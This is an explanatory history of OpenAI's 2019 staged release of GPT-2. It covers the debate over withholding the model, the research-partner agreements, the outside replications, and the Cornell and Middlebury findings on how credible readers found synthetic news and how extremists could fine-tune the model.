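# OpenAI's 2019 staged release of GPT-2 and the findings of its follow-up reports

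## What GPT-2 was and why OpenAI withheld it

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that generates text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory, announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions, because its staff feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released the other three in order of size over the next nine months, an approach it came to call staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), published in August 2019 and expanded that November, explains the decision. AI researchers normally shared their models freely, and in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, Axios said it knew of no earlier case in which a major research group had kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

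### The model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given some words, it computes for every word in its vocabulary the probability that this word comes next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. A user supplies an opening, and the program continues it by repeatedly picking a next word from the predicted probabilities and adding it to the end. The resulting text is called synthetic text, and the rule for picking each word is called the sampling method. For its published examples, OpenAI used top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most probable words and draws at random from those that remain.

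The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of real text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give the actual next word a higher probability. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Anyone who has the file of parameters, called the model's weights, can run and modify the model without its maker's involvement. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts to change its style or subject. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, and the resulting model could write product reviews for a requested star rating and category.

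GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its training data was 40GB of text from 8 million web pages. The researchers collected pages linked on the forum site Reddit, keeping only links that earned at least three points from other users, as a rough filter for quality. GPT-2 had largely the same design as GPT, OpenAI's model from the previous year, but more than ten times the parameters and training data.

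GPT-2's extra size made it more coherent over long passages. One test, LAMBADA, measures how well a model predicts a word that only the wider passage makes predictable. It is scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The previous record was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and OpenAI estimated that human readers would score about 1 to 2. The technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), also found that the model had begun to answer questions about a document without any training on that task.

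The best-known sample continued a made-up news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 invented a discoverer, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, and used his name consistently throughout the story, but it also gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen such samples by hand. The model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It repeated itself, changed subject without reason, and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

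OpenAI made four versions of GPT-2 and first gave their sizes as 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It later found a counting error and corrected the smaller three to 124 million, 355 million and 774 million. OpenAI acknowledged the error in a note added to its code repository.

### The February announcement

OpenAI listed four misuses it could foresee: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It released the technical paper, the 124-million-parameter model, and the code for sampling from it. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the dataset and the training code. However, the public repository contained some of the code needed for training, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*,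 Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. The licence asked users to use GPT-2 "responsibly". Shevlane doubts that this bound anyone and knows of no attempt to enforce it.

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, said that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and OpenAI thought GPT-2 might represent the early beginnings of such concerns. Researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated what to publish when a finding could do harm, and OpenAI argued that AI researchers would eventually need to do the same. It thought nobody could control the techniques behind GPT-2 without slowing AI in general, because they were basic to the whole field, so it withheld the finished model instead. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that only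 some had the means and that the delay would give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. It promised to revisit the question publicly in six months.

This argument holds even if GPT-2 was not uniquely dangerous and withholding it could only delay others' access to the technology. It does assume that the delay would be long enough to matter and that someone would use the time. OpenAI had little evidence for the first assumption. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that before February they were unsure whether, and how quickly, other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems. In the announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

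According to Shevlane's interviews, the worry grew through 2018 as staff played with the model and described it to outsiders as "deep fakes for text", after the doctored videos then in the news. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people urging OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was generating fake stories about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop in an airport and was startled by how good they had become. Cameron described another motive as "symbolic", because the field needed to start changing its publication habits while the stakes were low if it was to be ready when they rose. Staff were also motivated by competition with Google, whose researchers had published a related model in January 2019 and named the generation of realistic, long articles among its exciting uses. OpenAI's staff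 expected Google to release such work in the ordinary way, and wanted to frame the subject first.

### Was the danger real?

Many researchers doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news with AI, told James Vincent (2019) of The Verge that propagandists are rarely held back by the quality of their prose, since much misinformation consists of pieces copied from other stories. Rao added that spam filters check things like the sender's IP address and recent activity as well as the wording. He thought OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2019), a digital rights group, likewise complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks but nothing like a rigorous assessment of them.

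Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release on more general grounds in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), in the online magazine The Gradient. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb protects no one from it, but people who know that photographs can be altered are at least partly protected from being deceived. In Zhang's view, Stalin's retouchers succeeded because few people knew that photographs could be altered, and Photoshop has done limited damage because everyone knows what it does. The safest course with a deceptive technology is therefore to make it as widely familiar as possible. Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for direct misuse, citing contradictions in the unicorn story. This second argument is weaker than it first looked,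 because Zhang had linked to the wrong page of raw output and, after a correction from Alec Radford of OpenAI, conceded that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones.

The Gradient also printed a reply by Eric Zelikman, another Stanford student, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Zelikman's main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When someone flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with false comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording exposed the campaign. Paying people to write varied comments is slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments on any side of any question. Short comments also do not need the consistency that the unicorn story lacked. Zelikman thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because pictures mostly support what people say in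 words. People who learn to distrust pictures can still rely on language, but it is hard to see what they would rely on if they learned to distrust written comments.

Rao and Zelikman were to some extent talking about different abuses. A text generator adds little for someone faking a news article, since copying is easy and works well, but it could add a lot for someone posting a flood of fake comments, because copied comments expose the fraud. OpenAI's list covered both abuses without ranking them, and in February 2019 neither side had evidence of how people would use the model.

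Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI and later an author of the follow-up report, responded for the laboratory. He told Vincent that OpenAI had consulted outside experts, and that its warning concerned a broader class of increasingly capable text generators as well as GPT-2 itself. "We should have been more precise on that distinction," he said. Brundage also pointed out that publishing the full model would be irreversible. This is some reason to withhold the model even if the critics were right about the probable harm, because a laboratory can still publish the weights later. But it does not show how long the withholding should last.

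### The charge of publicity-seeking

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, on condition that they all publish at the same time. In a post reproduced by The Next Web, Matt Gardner, a researcher in the field, complained that journalists had seen the large model but, as far as Gardner knew, no outside researchers had. The Guardian's headline was "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse." François Chollet, who created the widely used Keras programming library, called the affair a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat.

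Zachary Lipton made this charge most fully in a 2019 blog post, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Lipton wrote that GPT-2 was good work but "straight down the middle" of current research, a step that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might take within a month or two. If so, withholding it achieved nothing, and the decision made sense only on the assumption that OpenAI was somehow special. Lipton allowed that the staff might be sincerely worried. Lipton had also considered machine-written text a risk since 2015, after training a network to forge product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, but objected to mixing a publicity campaign with a thin discussion of danger. When a reader replied that OpenAI had openly said it only hoped to buy a little time, Lipton answered that attempting to address a problem is not the same as answering it convincingly.

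Brundage said that OpenAI had told reporters the model sometimes broke down and had hoped they would notice this when they tried it, but they noticed it less than OpenAI had expected. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, offered a more candid defence in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). As a non-profit, OpenAI stood to gain donations from press coverage, and outsiders could not prove that this was not the main motive. Lowe knew many of the people involved and believed them, but he thought the questions they had raised deserved an answer even if OpenAI had acted out of greed or a desire for hype. Other laboratories had published comparable work, such as DeepMind's speech generator WaveNet, without publicly discussing its possible misuse.

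Cameron's later account to Shevlane partly supports both camps. OpenAI wanted to make a public point and to shape the discussion before Google did, so the critics were right that the announcement was partly a message. But Cameron also described real alarm inside the laboratory. Cameron had a stake in the matter and was recalling it later, but the account is not especially flattering, and a wholly invented motive would probably have left out the race with Google.

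### Who bore the cost

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, made probably the most damaging objection. She had already called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter. Her objection was that withholding GPT-2 stopped the wrong people, because rebuilding it took computing power that most academics could not afford but that a determined and well-funded group, such as a state running online propaganda, could obtain fairly easily. In a panel discussion reported by VentureBeat, she said the burden fell hardest on students and researchers in marginalised communities, who had the least access to resources.

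Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of training a similar model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). The earlier GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. A model ten times larger would need about 80 to train in the same time, or ten rented servers at roughly $5,300 each. That came to around $50,000, and perhaps twice as much after trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. Howard concluded that withholding the model gave people at least a couple of months of useful "breathing room", but that it shut out small organisations while leaving a foreign power free to spend the money. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. The delay proved longer than a couple of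 months, as students published a similar model in August.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that withholding GPT-2 would weaken the custom of publishing AI research openly. Google had released its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier, and a wave of research had followed. If OpenAI could break with that custom on its own authority, companies with commercial reasons for secrecy might do the same. The group also rejected OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a vendor about a flaw and waiting for a fix before publishing. Synthetic text has no vendor who could fix it, and OpenAI had set no release date.

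Brundage replied that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the trade-off and was considering inviting more people to test the model. On the panel, he and a colleague, Amanda Askell, said that OpenAI had thought about giving vetted researchers access. The two sides disagreed less about access than the tone of their quarrel suggests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted the full model to go at least to academics, and Zelikman, who defended the decision, would have given it to some non-profit institutions under contract. Zhang, who opposed the decision, accepted a short delay for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, provided that OpenAI named a date. In May 2019 OpenAI partly adopted these ideas. It began sharing the larger models with selected research partners and committed to staged release, but still set no date for releasing the full model.

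## The four releases, the research partners and the replications

In February 2019 OpenAI had promised only to revisit its decision, not to release the larger models, and Shevlane notes that the policy looked at first like a partial release. OpenAI set out the staged plan in May, in an update to the announcement. It would publish the models gradually, leaving time after each stage for people to study them, discuss their implications and judge the effects of the release. The stages, as Solaiman and colleagues list them, were these (M stands for million parameters):

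| Date (2019) | Model | What OpenAI published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124M | Announcement, technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 355M | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774M | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Expanded report, a stronger detector, updated documentation |

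### OpenAI's reasons for each release

In May OpenAI judged that the 355M model carried more risk of misuse than the smallest model but much less than the largest, which produced coherent text more easily. It also thought many groups could already train a model as good as the 355M version, so withholding it would achieve little. Alongside the model, OpenAI published about 250,000 output samples for each combination of model and sampling setting. These included text from the two larger models it was still withholding, so outsiders could study those models' bias and work on detection without the weights.

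The same update listed what OpenAI had considered:

- how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much of the work of producing the text people would still have to do
- how likely others were to replicate the model and publish it, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, and experts' guesses about uses nobody could observe
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as the generator of product reviews
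- how much demand there was for beneficial uses
- advice from experts and affected groups.

OpenAI set no threshold for any of these factors, and it did not say how much weight each one carried or what finding would stop a release. It admitted that it was still unsure about some of them. It promised to share its "heuristics for release decisions" in August. The August report contains findings on several of the factors but no rule for combining them.

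OpenAI came closest to setting a threshold for release when it discussed detection. In its August post, it estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to work in practice, and that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. It released the 774M model anyway, and in November it released the full model with a detector that caught about 95% of its output. OpenAI evidently did not treat 99.9% accuracy as a condition for release.

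Solaiman and colleagues attributed the August release to a lack of evidence of misuse, the range of beneficial uses and the progress of talks with other researchers. People were already using GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry. But OpenAI said that research on how convincing readers found synthetic text had made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. Even so, it now planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's finding or misuse of the 774M model changed its mind. In February, by contrast, it had withheld the full model without evidence of harm.

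In November OpenAI reported that it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited the Cornell partners' finding that readers rated the full model's text only marginally more credible than the 774M model's. This made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model, because the extra risk seemed small. The argument is weaker than it seems, because it compares each model only with the one before it. Small increases can add up over several releases, and the same survey found a significant difference between the full model and the 355M version.

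By then the schedule did little to limit access to large language models, because other groups had released models larger than GPT-2 since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed, admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

### The research partners

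OpenAI chose four outside groups to study the larger models before their release. Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by language models. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", inputs designed to reveal a model's tendency to produce certain kinds of output. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes GPT-2 on specialised texts, and whether a detector for one model works on another.

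OpenAI called this partnership-based sharing. Partners signed a legal agreement and received the model itself, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both. The summary of the agreement that Solaiman and colleagues published contains these main terms:

- The partner could use the model only for research purposes listed in its own contract. It could not pass the model on, use it commercially or publish derivative works without permission.
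- It had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and submit a written report at the end.
- It had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, for a safety review. It could publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.
- OpenAI's liability was tightly limited, and the partner's was unlimited.
- Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

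These terms gave OpenAI a lot of power over research that was supposed to inform its own decision. The safety clause protected partners from a veto on results that were merely embarrassing, but the summary mentions no outside arbiter of what counts as a safety ground. The most important thing a partner could discover was that the model was easy to misuse, and OpenAI could have blocked that result by calling it dangerous to publish.

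OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause this way. CTEC found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI publicised this in its post announcing the final release. OpenAI's conduct in 2019 is therefore reassuring, but the contract is less so, and OpenAI published it as a template for other organisations. The unlimited liability probably also affected who was willing to sign. Solaiman and colleagues mention extensive negotiations and thank prospective partners whether or not they joined.

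Some researchers who wanted to study the model could not get useful access. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration version of the second- or third-largest model. The group could not examine the weights or change the sampling method, as it needed to in order to study how an adversary might evade detection, so it built its own model.

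The appendices of the November report include results only from Cornell and CTEC. Solaiman and colleagues describe Oregon's bias probes as still in development. OpenAI therefore made its final decision without published results from two of its four partners, including the one studying whether fine-tuning defeats detection. OpenAI may have learned more privately from the partners' regular updates.

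### Other groups build their own

Zellers's group, which included researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, published its model, GROVER, in late May 2019. GROVER resembled GPT-2, but the group had trained it on news articles to generate fake ones and to detect them. The project took about two months. The group withheld its largest generator from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email. The vetting was light. Zellers told Shevlane that he searched for the sender's name online, and that an academic email address might help.

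Unlike OpenAI, Zellers thought withholding such models was the greater risk, because researchers could not develop defences against a system they could not study. But he held back the largest version, partly because other researchers were worried and he did not want to "rub people the wrong way". The group released it in September. On the project's code page, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues wrote that they saw little harm in releasing it because several months had passed and other large models were now public.

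Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he wrote that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, and Google had given him free computing power that he later valued at around $43,000.

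OpenAI staff, including its policy head Jack Clark, told Leahy more about possible misuse, but he still leaned towards publishing his model. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of far more advanced AI. Shlegeris thought that releasing GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he argued that laboratories would one day build dangerous systems, and that before then the field needed to get used to letting people delay releases for safety. Leahy accepted this and explained his decision in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, writing that researchers should not have to fear ridicule for delaying a release. His model turned out to be weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, which makes the episode a less impressive test of restraint than it first appeared.

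Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a 1.5-billion-parameter replication of GPT-2 with its weights on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774M version. According to Shevlane, its perplexity scores were generally slightly worse than those of the full GPT-2 but better than those of the 774M model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated the cost of training at about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and that two students with no experience of language modelling had shown it was not. They also thought large models were the best tool for detecting synthetic text.

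The students, Gokaslan and Cohen, built the first public equivalent of the full GPT-2 by adapting GROVER's code. Zellers's group had withheld its largest generator but published the code for training it. Gokaslan and Cohen also had to reconstruct OpenAI's training data by collecting pages linked on Reddit. They published the collection as OpenWebText, and in 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

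The two Brown students and Leahy all relied on free computing from Google, so the work was harder than "two students did it" suggests. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the Brown project had used about $500,000 worth, most of it wasted on training ten versions when the first turned out to be the best. He thought a patient person could train one model for under $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to help, because well-known models trained on its chips were good advertising for them. It was also somewhat aware of the controversy, and after the attention Leahy had received, the Google team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

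In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users specify the style of its text, such as that of a post on a conspiracy theory forum. Salesforce's researchers discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies and other groups together, but did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

Several other companies limited what they released. Hugging Face, which made conversational AI, had trained its own version of GPT-2 and said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, given how much Hugging Face had borrowed from it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345M version of its text generator out of respect for OpenAI's caution, although it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. The chip company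 NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2, and published the code but not the weights. Cameron attributed this to fear of bad publicity. The code still made replication easier because it showed how to split the training of a large model across many NVIDIA processors.

### Did the delay buy time?

Shevlane estimates that a malicious user would have had to wait four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The lower figure presumably allows for how easily someone could have obtained GROVER by email. A public model of about the same quality appeared just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. The delay was longer than the month or two that an assistant professor at New York University, quoted by Shevlane, had thought one person would need to produce one.

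However, most of the delay depended on other groups' restraint rather than the difficulty of building the model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a model of the full size. They held back for reasons such as courtesy to OpenAI and fear of bad publicity, which might not hold for a model that was more valuable to publish. OpenAI had hoped to limit the number of groups able to release an equivalent, but one group that disagreed was enough to end the delay. Withholding the model for the last eleven weeks, from the Brown release to OpenAI's own in November, probably protected very little.

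The delay also did little to hinder the most capable adversaries. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources. Well-funded groups, such as those working for states, could train a model themselves, an objection Anandkumar had raised in February.

OpenAI and its partners used some of the time to run surveys, test propaganda and build detectors, work that did not exist in February. But Cameron recalled a colleague warning in April that OpenAI was "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions, and OpenAI did not announce the partnerships until May. Releasing the full model at once would have let far more researchers start work in February. It would also have removed one of the Brown students' motives, since they had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. Staged release therefore gave the field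 more time to prepare but reduced the number of people who could help. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much harm an immediate release would have caused, which nobody could measure.

### The three recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues drew three recommendations from the experience. Each corresponds to a problem that OpenAI had met.

The first was to build frameworks for weighing the benefits and harms of publication. The authors had found this difficult and wanted people from outside AI to take part when a system would affect the wider public. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss publication. According to Shevlane, the guests could not agree on whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it.

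The report also called for infrastructure that would let more people analyse risks before a release. Negotiating a separate contract with every partner was slow, so the authors suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics projects do with data. They acknowledged that each additional partner makes a leak or hack more likely, and that private sharing can disadvantage researchers without much computing power. Zellers (2019), in *Why We Released Grover*, proposed that reviewers, rather than the laboratory, decide whether to release a larger model. Members of the research community would first study the code of a smaller model, and the reviewers would then vote. Zellers admitted that this sketch had unresolved problems, including that a small model may not reveal what a larger one can do.

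The last recommendation was to build channels of communication between laboratories. OpenAI had struggled to learn how far other groups had got with their replications, because researchers usually keep unpublished work private. Gokaslan and Cohen, in turn, had emailed GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions and got no reply. It is unclear whether an answer would have changed their plans, but Leahy's case suggests that a conversation was worth trying. By November OpenAI was in touch with all three, and Solaiman and colleagues thank them for comments on the report.

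### Staging after GPT-2

OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that this had revealed that CLIP could steer other programs to generate pictures, a use the team had not given much thought to. But OpenAI had already taken a different approach with GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. It kept the weights private and offered access through an API, which runs the model on the company's computers and returns the output to users.

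Cost is part of the reason. Salesforce's researchers estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while fine-tuning Google's BERT for a task cost about $3. Once a laboratory publishes the weights, almost anyone can adapt the model cheaply, and the laboratory loses its main chance to influence how people use it. With an API, it can admit users gradually and cut off access if something goes wrong. Shevlane also found that OpenAI brought in outside researchers more easily under the GPT-3 arrangement than through the GPT-2 partnerships, although they still used the model on OpenAI's terms.

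More recently, OpenAI has staged access among its own staff before any public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access and designed new tests. It could not have paused access to GPT-2 after publishing the weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring.

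OpenAI now also sets thresholds in advance, which it did not do in 2019. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model whose capabilities reach the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development. These rules are more definite than the May 2019 list of factors, but "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. The company now also answers to outside standards, and OpenAI (2026) describes how its practices correspond to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

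## What the reports found about persuasion, misuse and bias

OpenAI had no fixed thresholds for releasing GPT-2, so its decisions depended heavily on what its staff and partners learned between releases. The evidence it cited most directly came from surveys by Sarah Kreps, a Cornell government professor, and Miles McCain, a digital privacy advocate who founded the group Politiwatch. The surveys tested whether American readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2.

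### Hand-picked stories

Kreps and McCain imagined a disinformation campaign in which a person invents the opening of a news story and GPT-2 writes the rest. To imitate this, they gave the model the first one or two paragraphs of a real New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They collected 20 continuations from each of the three largest versions and kept the three or four most readable from each. Each respondent read the real opening, followed by either one of these continuations or the rest of the real article. They then rated the story's credibility.

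In August 2019 Solaiman and colleagues reported that readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real Times article, and one story from the 774M model scored higher than the article. But with only about 100 readers per story, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance, so the survey was too small to rule out a difference between the larger models' best stories and the article.

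OpenAI wrote in its August post that 72% of readers "in one cohort" found the synthetic articles credible, against 83% for real ones. These figures come from the survey of the 355M model, which had about 500 respondents. That model had been public since May, and the comparison did not cover the 774M model that OpenAI was releasing that day. Al Majalla's *Not Your Father’s Bots*, a reprint of Kreps and McCain's article for Foreign Affairs, reports that 72% was the score of the best of three hand-picked stories and that the worst scored 58%.

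About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media. About the same proportion of those who read the least credible synthetic story said the same, so a story may not need to be especially believable to spread.

Stories could also seem credible despite factual errors. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) presents the full research and reprints the stories in its methods appendix. In one, a real congressman, Ted Lieu, chairs a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee" that does not exist. Another says that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The appendix lists both mistakes among the kinds of error the researchers meant to screen out. Readers were still shown both stories, and at least 58% of each group found them credible.

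### Stories nobody had picked

The summer surveys tested GPT-2 with a person discarding its failures. In October, Kreps and McCain tested it without anyone selecting the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the same three models, all from the first sentence of the North Korea article, and a short program removed advertising lines and unfinished final sentences. For each model, about 200 respondents each read a different story.

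Respondents rated how believable, accurate and clear their story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10, calling the result the credibility index. The total can be anything from 3 to 12, so the rescaling amounts to subtracting 2:

credibility index = believable + accurate + clear − 2

Ratings of 3, 3 and 2, for example, give an index of 6. The averages were as follows:

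| Model | Mean credibility index | Equivalent average rating (1–4) | Rise over the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 355M | 6.07 | 2.69 | – |
| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 2.97 | 0.19 |

Readers gave the full model's stories, which no human had edited, an average rating very close to 3, meaning "somewhat" believable.

The 355M model scored significantly lower than both larger ones, but the difference between the 774M and full models was not statistically significant. Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents, which would happen only if the difference is real. They also noted that the full model's best stories did better, with 38 readers giving a score of 9 or 10, against 28 for the 774M model. But a difference of ten readers in groups of 200 could be chance. When the researchers compared the whole distribution of scores, they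 got a p-value of 0.956, so two equally credible models would produce a gap at least that large about 96% of the time.

The October survey had no human-written article for comparison, so it cannot show how close 6.91 is to the score real news would get. GPT-2 wrote every story from the same sentence about a ship, and it might do better or worse on other topics, such as a local crime or a vaccine. The respondents were more often female, Democratic and university-educated than Americans in general. Kreps and McCain thought this would make them sharper readers and so lower the scores.

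Many respondents complained that they could not follow the logic of their story. One pointed out that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected "fake news", but none suggested that a machine had written it. Respondents were asked only what they had in mind when they rated the story's credibility, and in 2019 few people would have thought of a machine unprompted.

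### Was the last step small?

OpenAI wrote in November that the small rise over the 774M model made it more inclined to release the full model. Taken alone, this is reasonable, because anyone could already download the 774M model, so the extra harm from the full model depended on how much better it was.

The larger rise, of 0.65 points, came with the 774M model. OpenAI released that model in August, two months before the October survey measured the rise, although the summer surveys had already pointed to an increase from 66% to about 75%. If OpenAI had held back both the 774M and 1.5B models until October, it would have weighed a rise of 0.84 points over the largest public model. By November the 774M model was the baseline, so the 1.5B model added only 0.19 points.

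Still, a rise of 0.84 points is small, about a quarter of a step on each four-point question, and it is hard to argue that it should have stopped the release.

Average credibility is also an incomplete measure of risk because it leaves out the work of sorting usable stories from bad ones. In the summer the researchers threw away at least 16 of every 20 stories, and in October they threw away none. A propagandist who can skip this sorting saves most of the labour, even if the best stories are no more convincing than before. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as output became more reliable. The surveys did not measure how much work the full model would save compared with the 774M version.

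### Belief and persuasion

In September 2019 Kreps and her colleagues tested whether synthetic news changes people's minds, which is a separate question from whether they believe it. The 1,506 respondents read news about a caravan of Central American migrants heading for the United States. The researchers took one article each from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News, to represent the left, centre and right. The full GPT-2 wrote 20 continuations from the first sentence of each article, and two people ranked them to find the best. Respondents read an original article, a synthetic version, or the synthetic version with a warning that it might contain false or AI-generated content.

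Kreps and colleagues concluded that people largely could not tell synthetic stories from human ones and that readers' politics affected which stories they believed. But reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* gives the example of the wall on the Mexican border, which Republicans supported and Democrats opposed whatever they had read.

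This result is reassuring but narrow. Each person read one story, whereas a real campaign might reach the same person for months, and most Americans already had firm opinions about the border wall. The research was also linked to OpenAI, which employed Brundage and gave the Cornell team early access under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the work from personal research funds, and the team published its data.

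In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain warned against concluding that misinformation is harmless. They pointed out that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that spread propaganda around the 2016 American election, was trying to harden people's existing views rather than change them. A flood of synthetic news might also make people stop paying attention to news altogether. These harms are plausible, but the surveys measured opinions just after a single story, so they could not detect either harm or rule it out.

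Research on GPT-3 had a more worrying result. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for AI research, described an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 the main point of an existing article in a sentence or two and had it write propaganda making the same point. They measured how persuasive readers found it and concluded that foreign actors could use AI to generate persuasive propaganda. GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2, but the task was also different, because GPT-3 wrote articles arguing for a chosen point, while the GPT-2 stories only continued a news item. Kreps and McCain had noted in 2019 that it was hard to make GPT-2 argue for a particular view.

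### Extremist propaganda

Fine-tuning is one way around that difficulty, and the Middlebury researchers at CTEC tested it. They thought extremists might care less about fake news than about flooding online discussions with commentary to attract recruits and signal to existing members. These comments have to express the intended ideology but need only loosely fit the conversation, so GPT-2's tendency to wander off topic is less of an obstacle.

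CTEC fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism. To check whether each copy's output matched its ideology, the researchers read the texts, compared the most distinctive words in each set, and used algorithms that group texts by vocabulary to see whether the four ideologies fell into separate groups.

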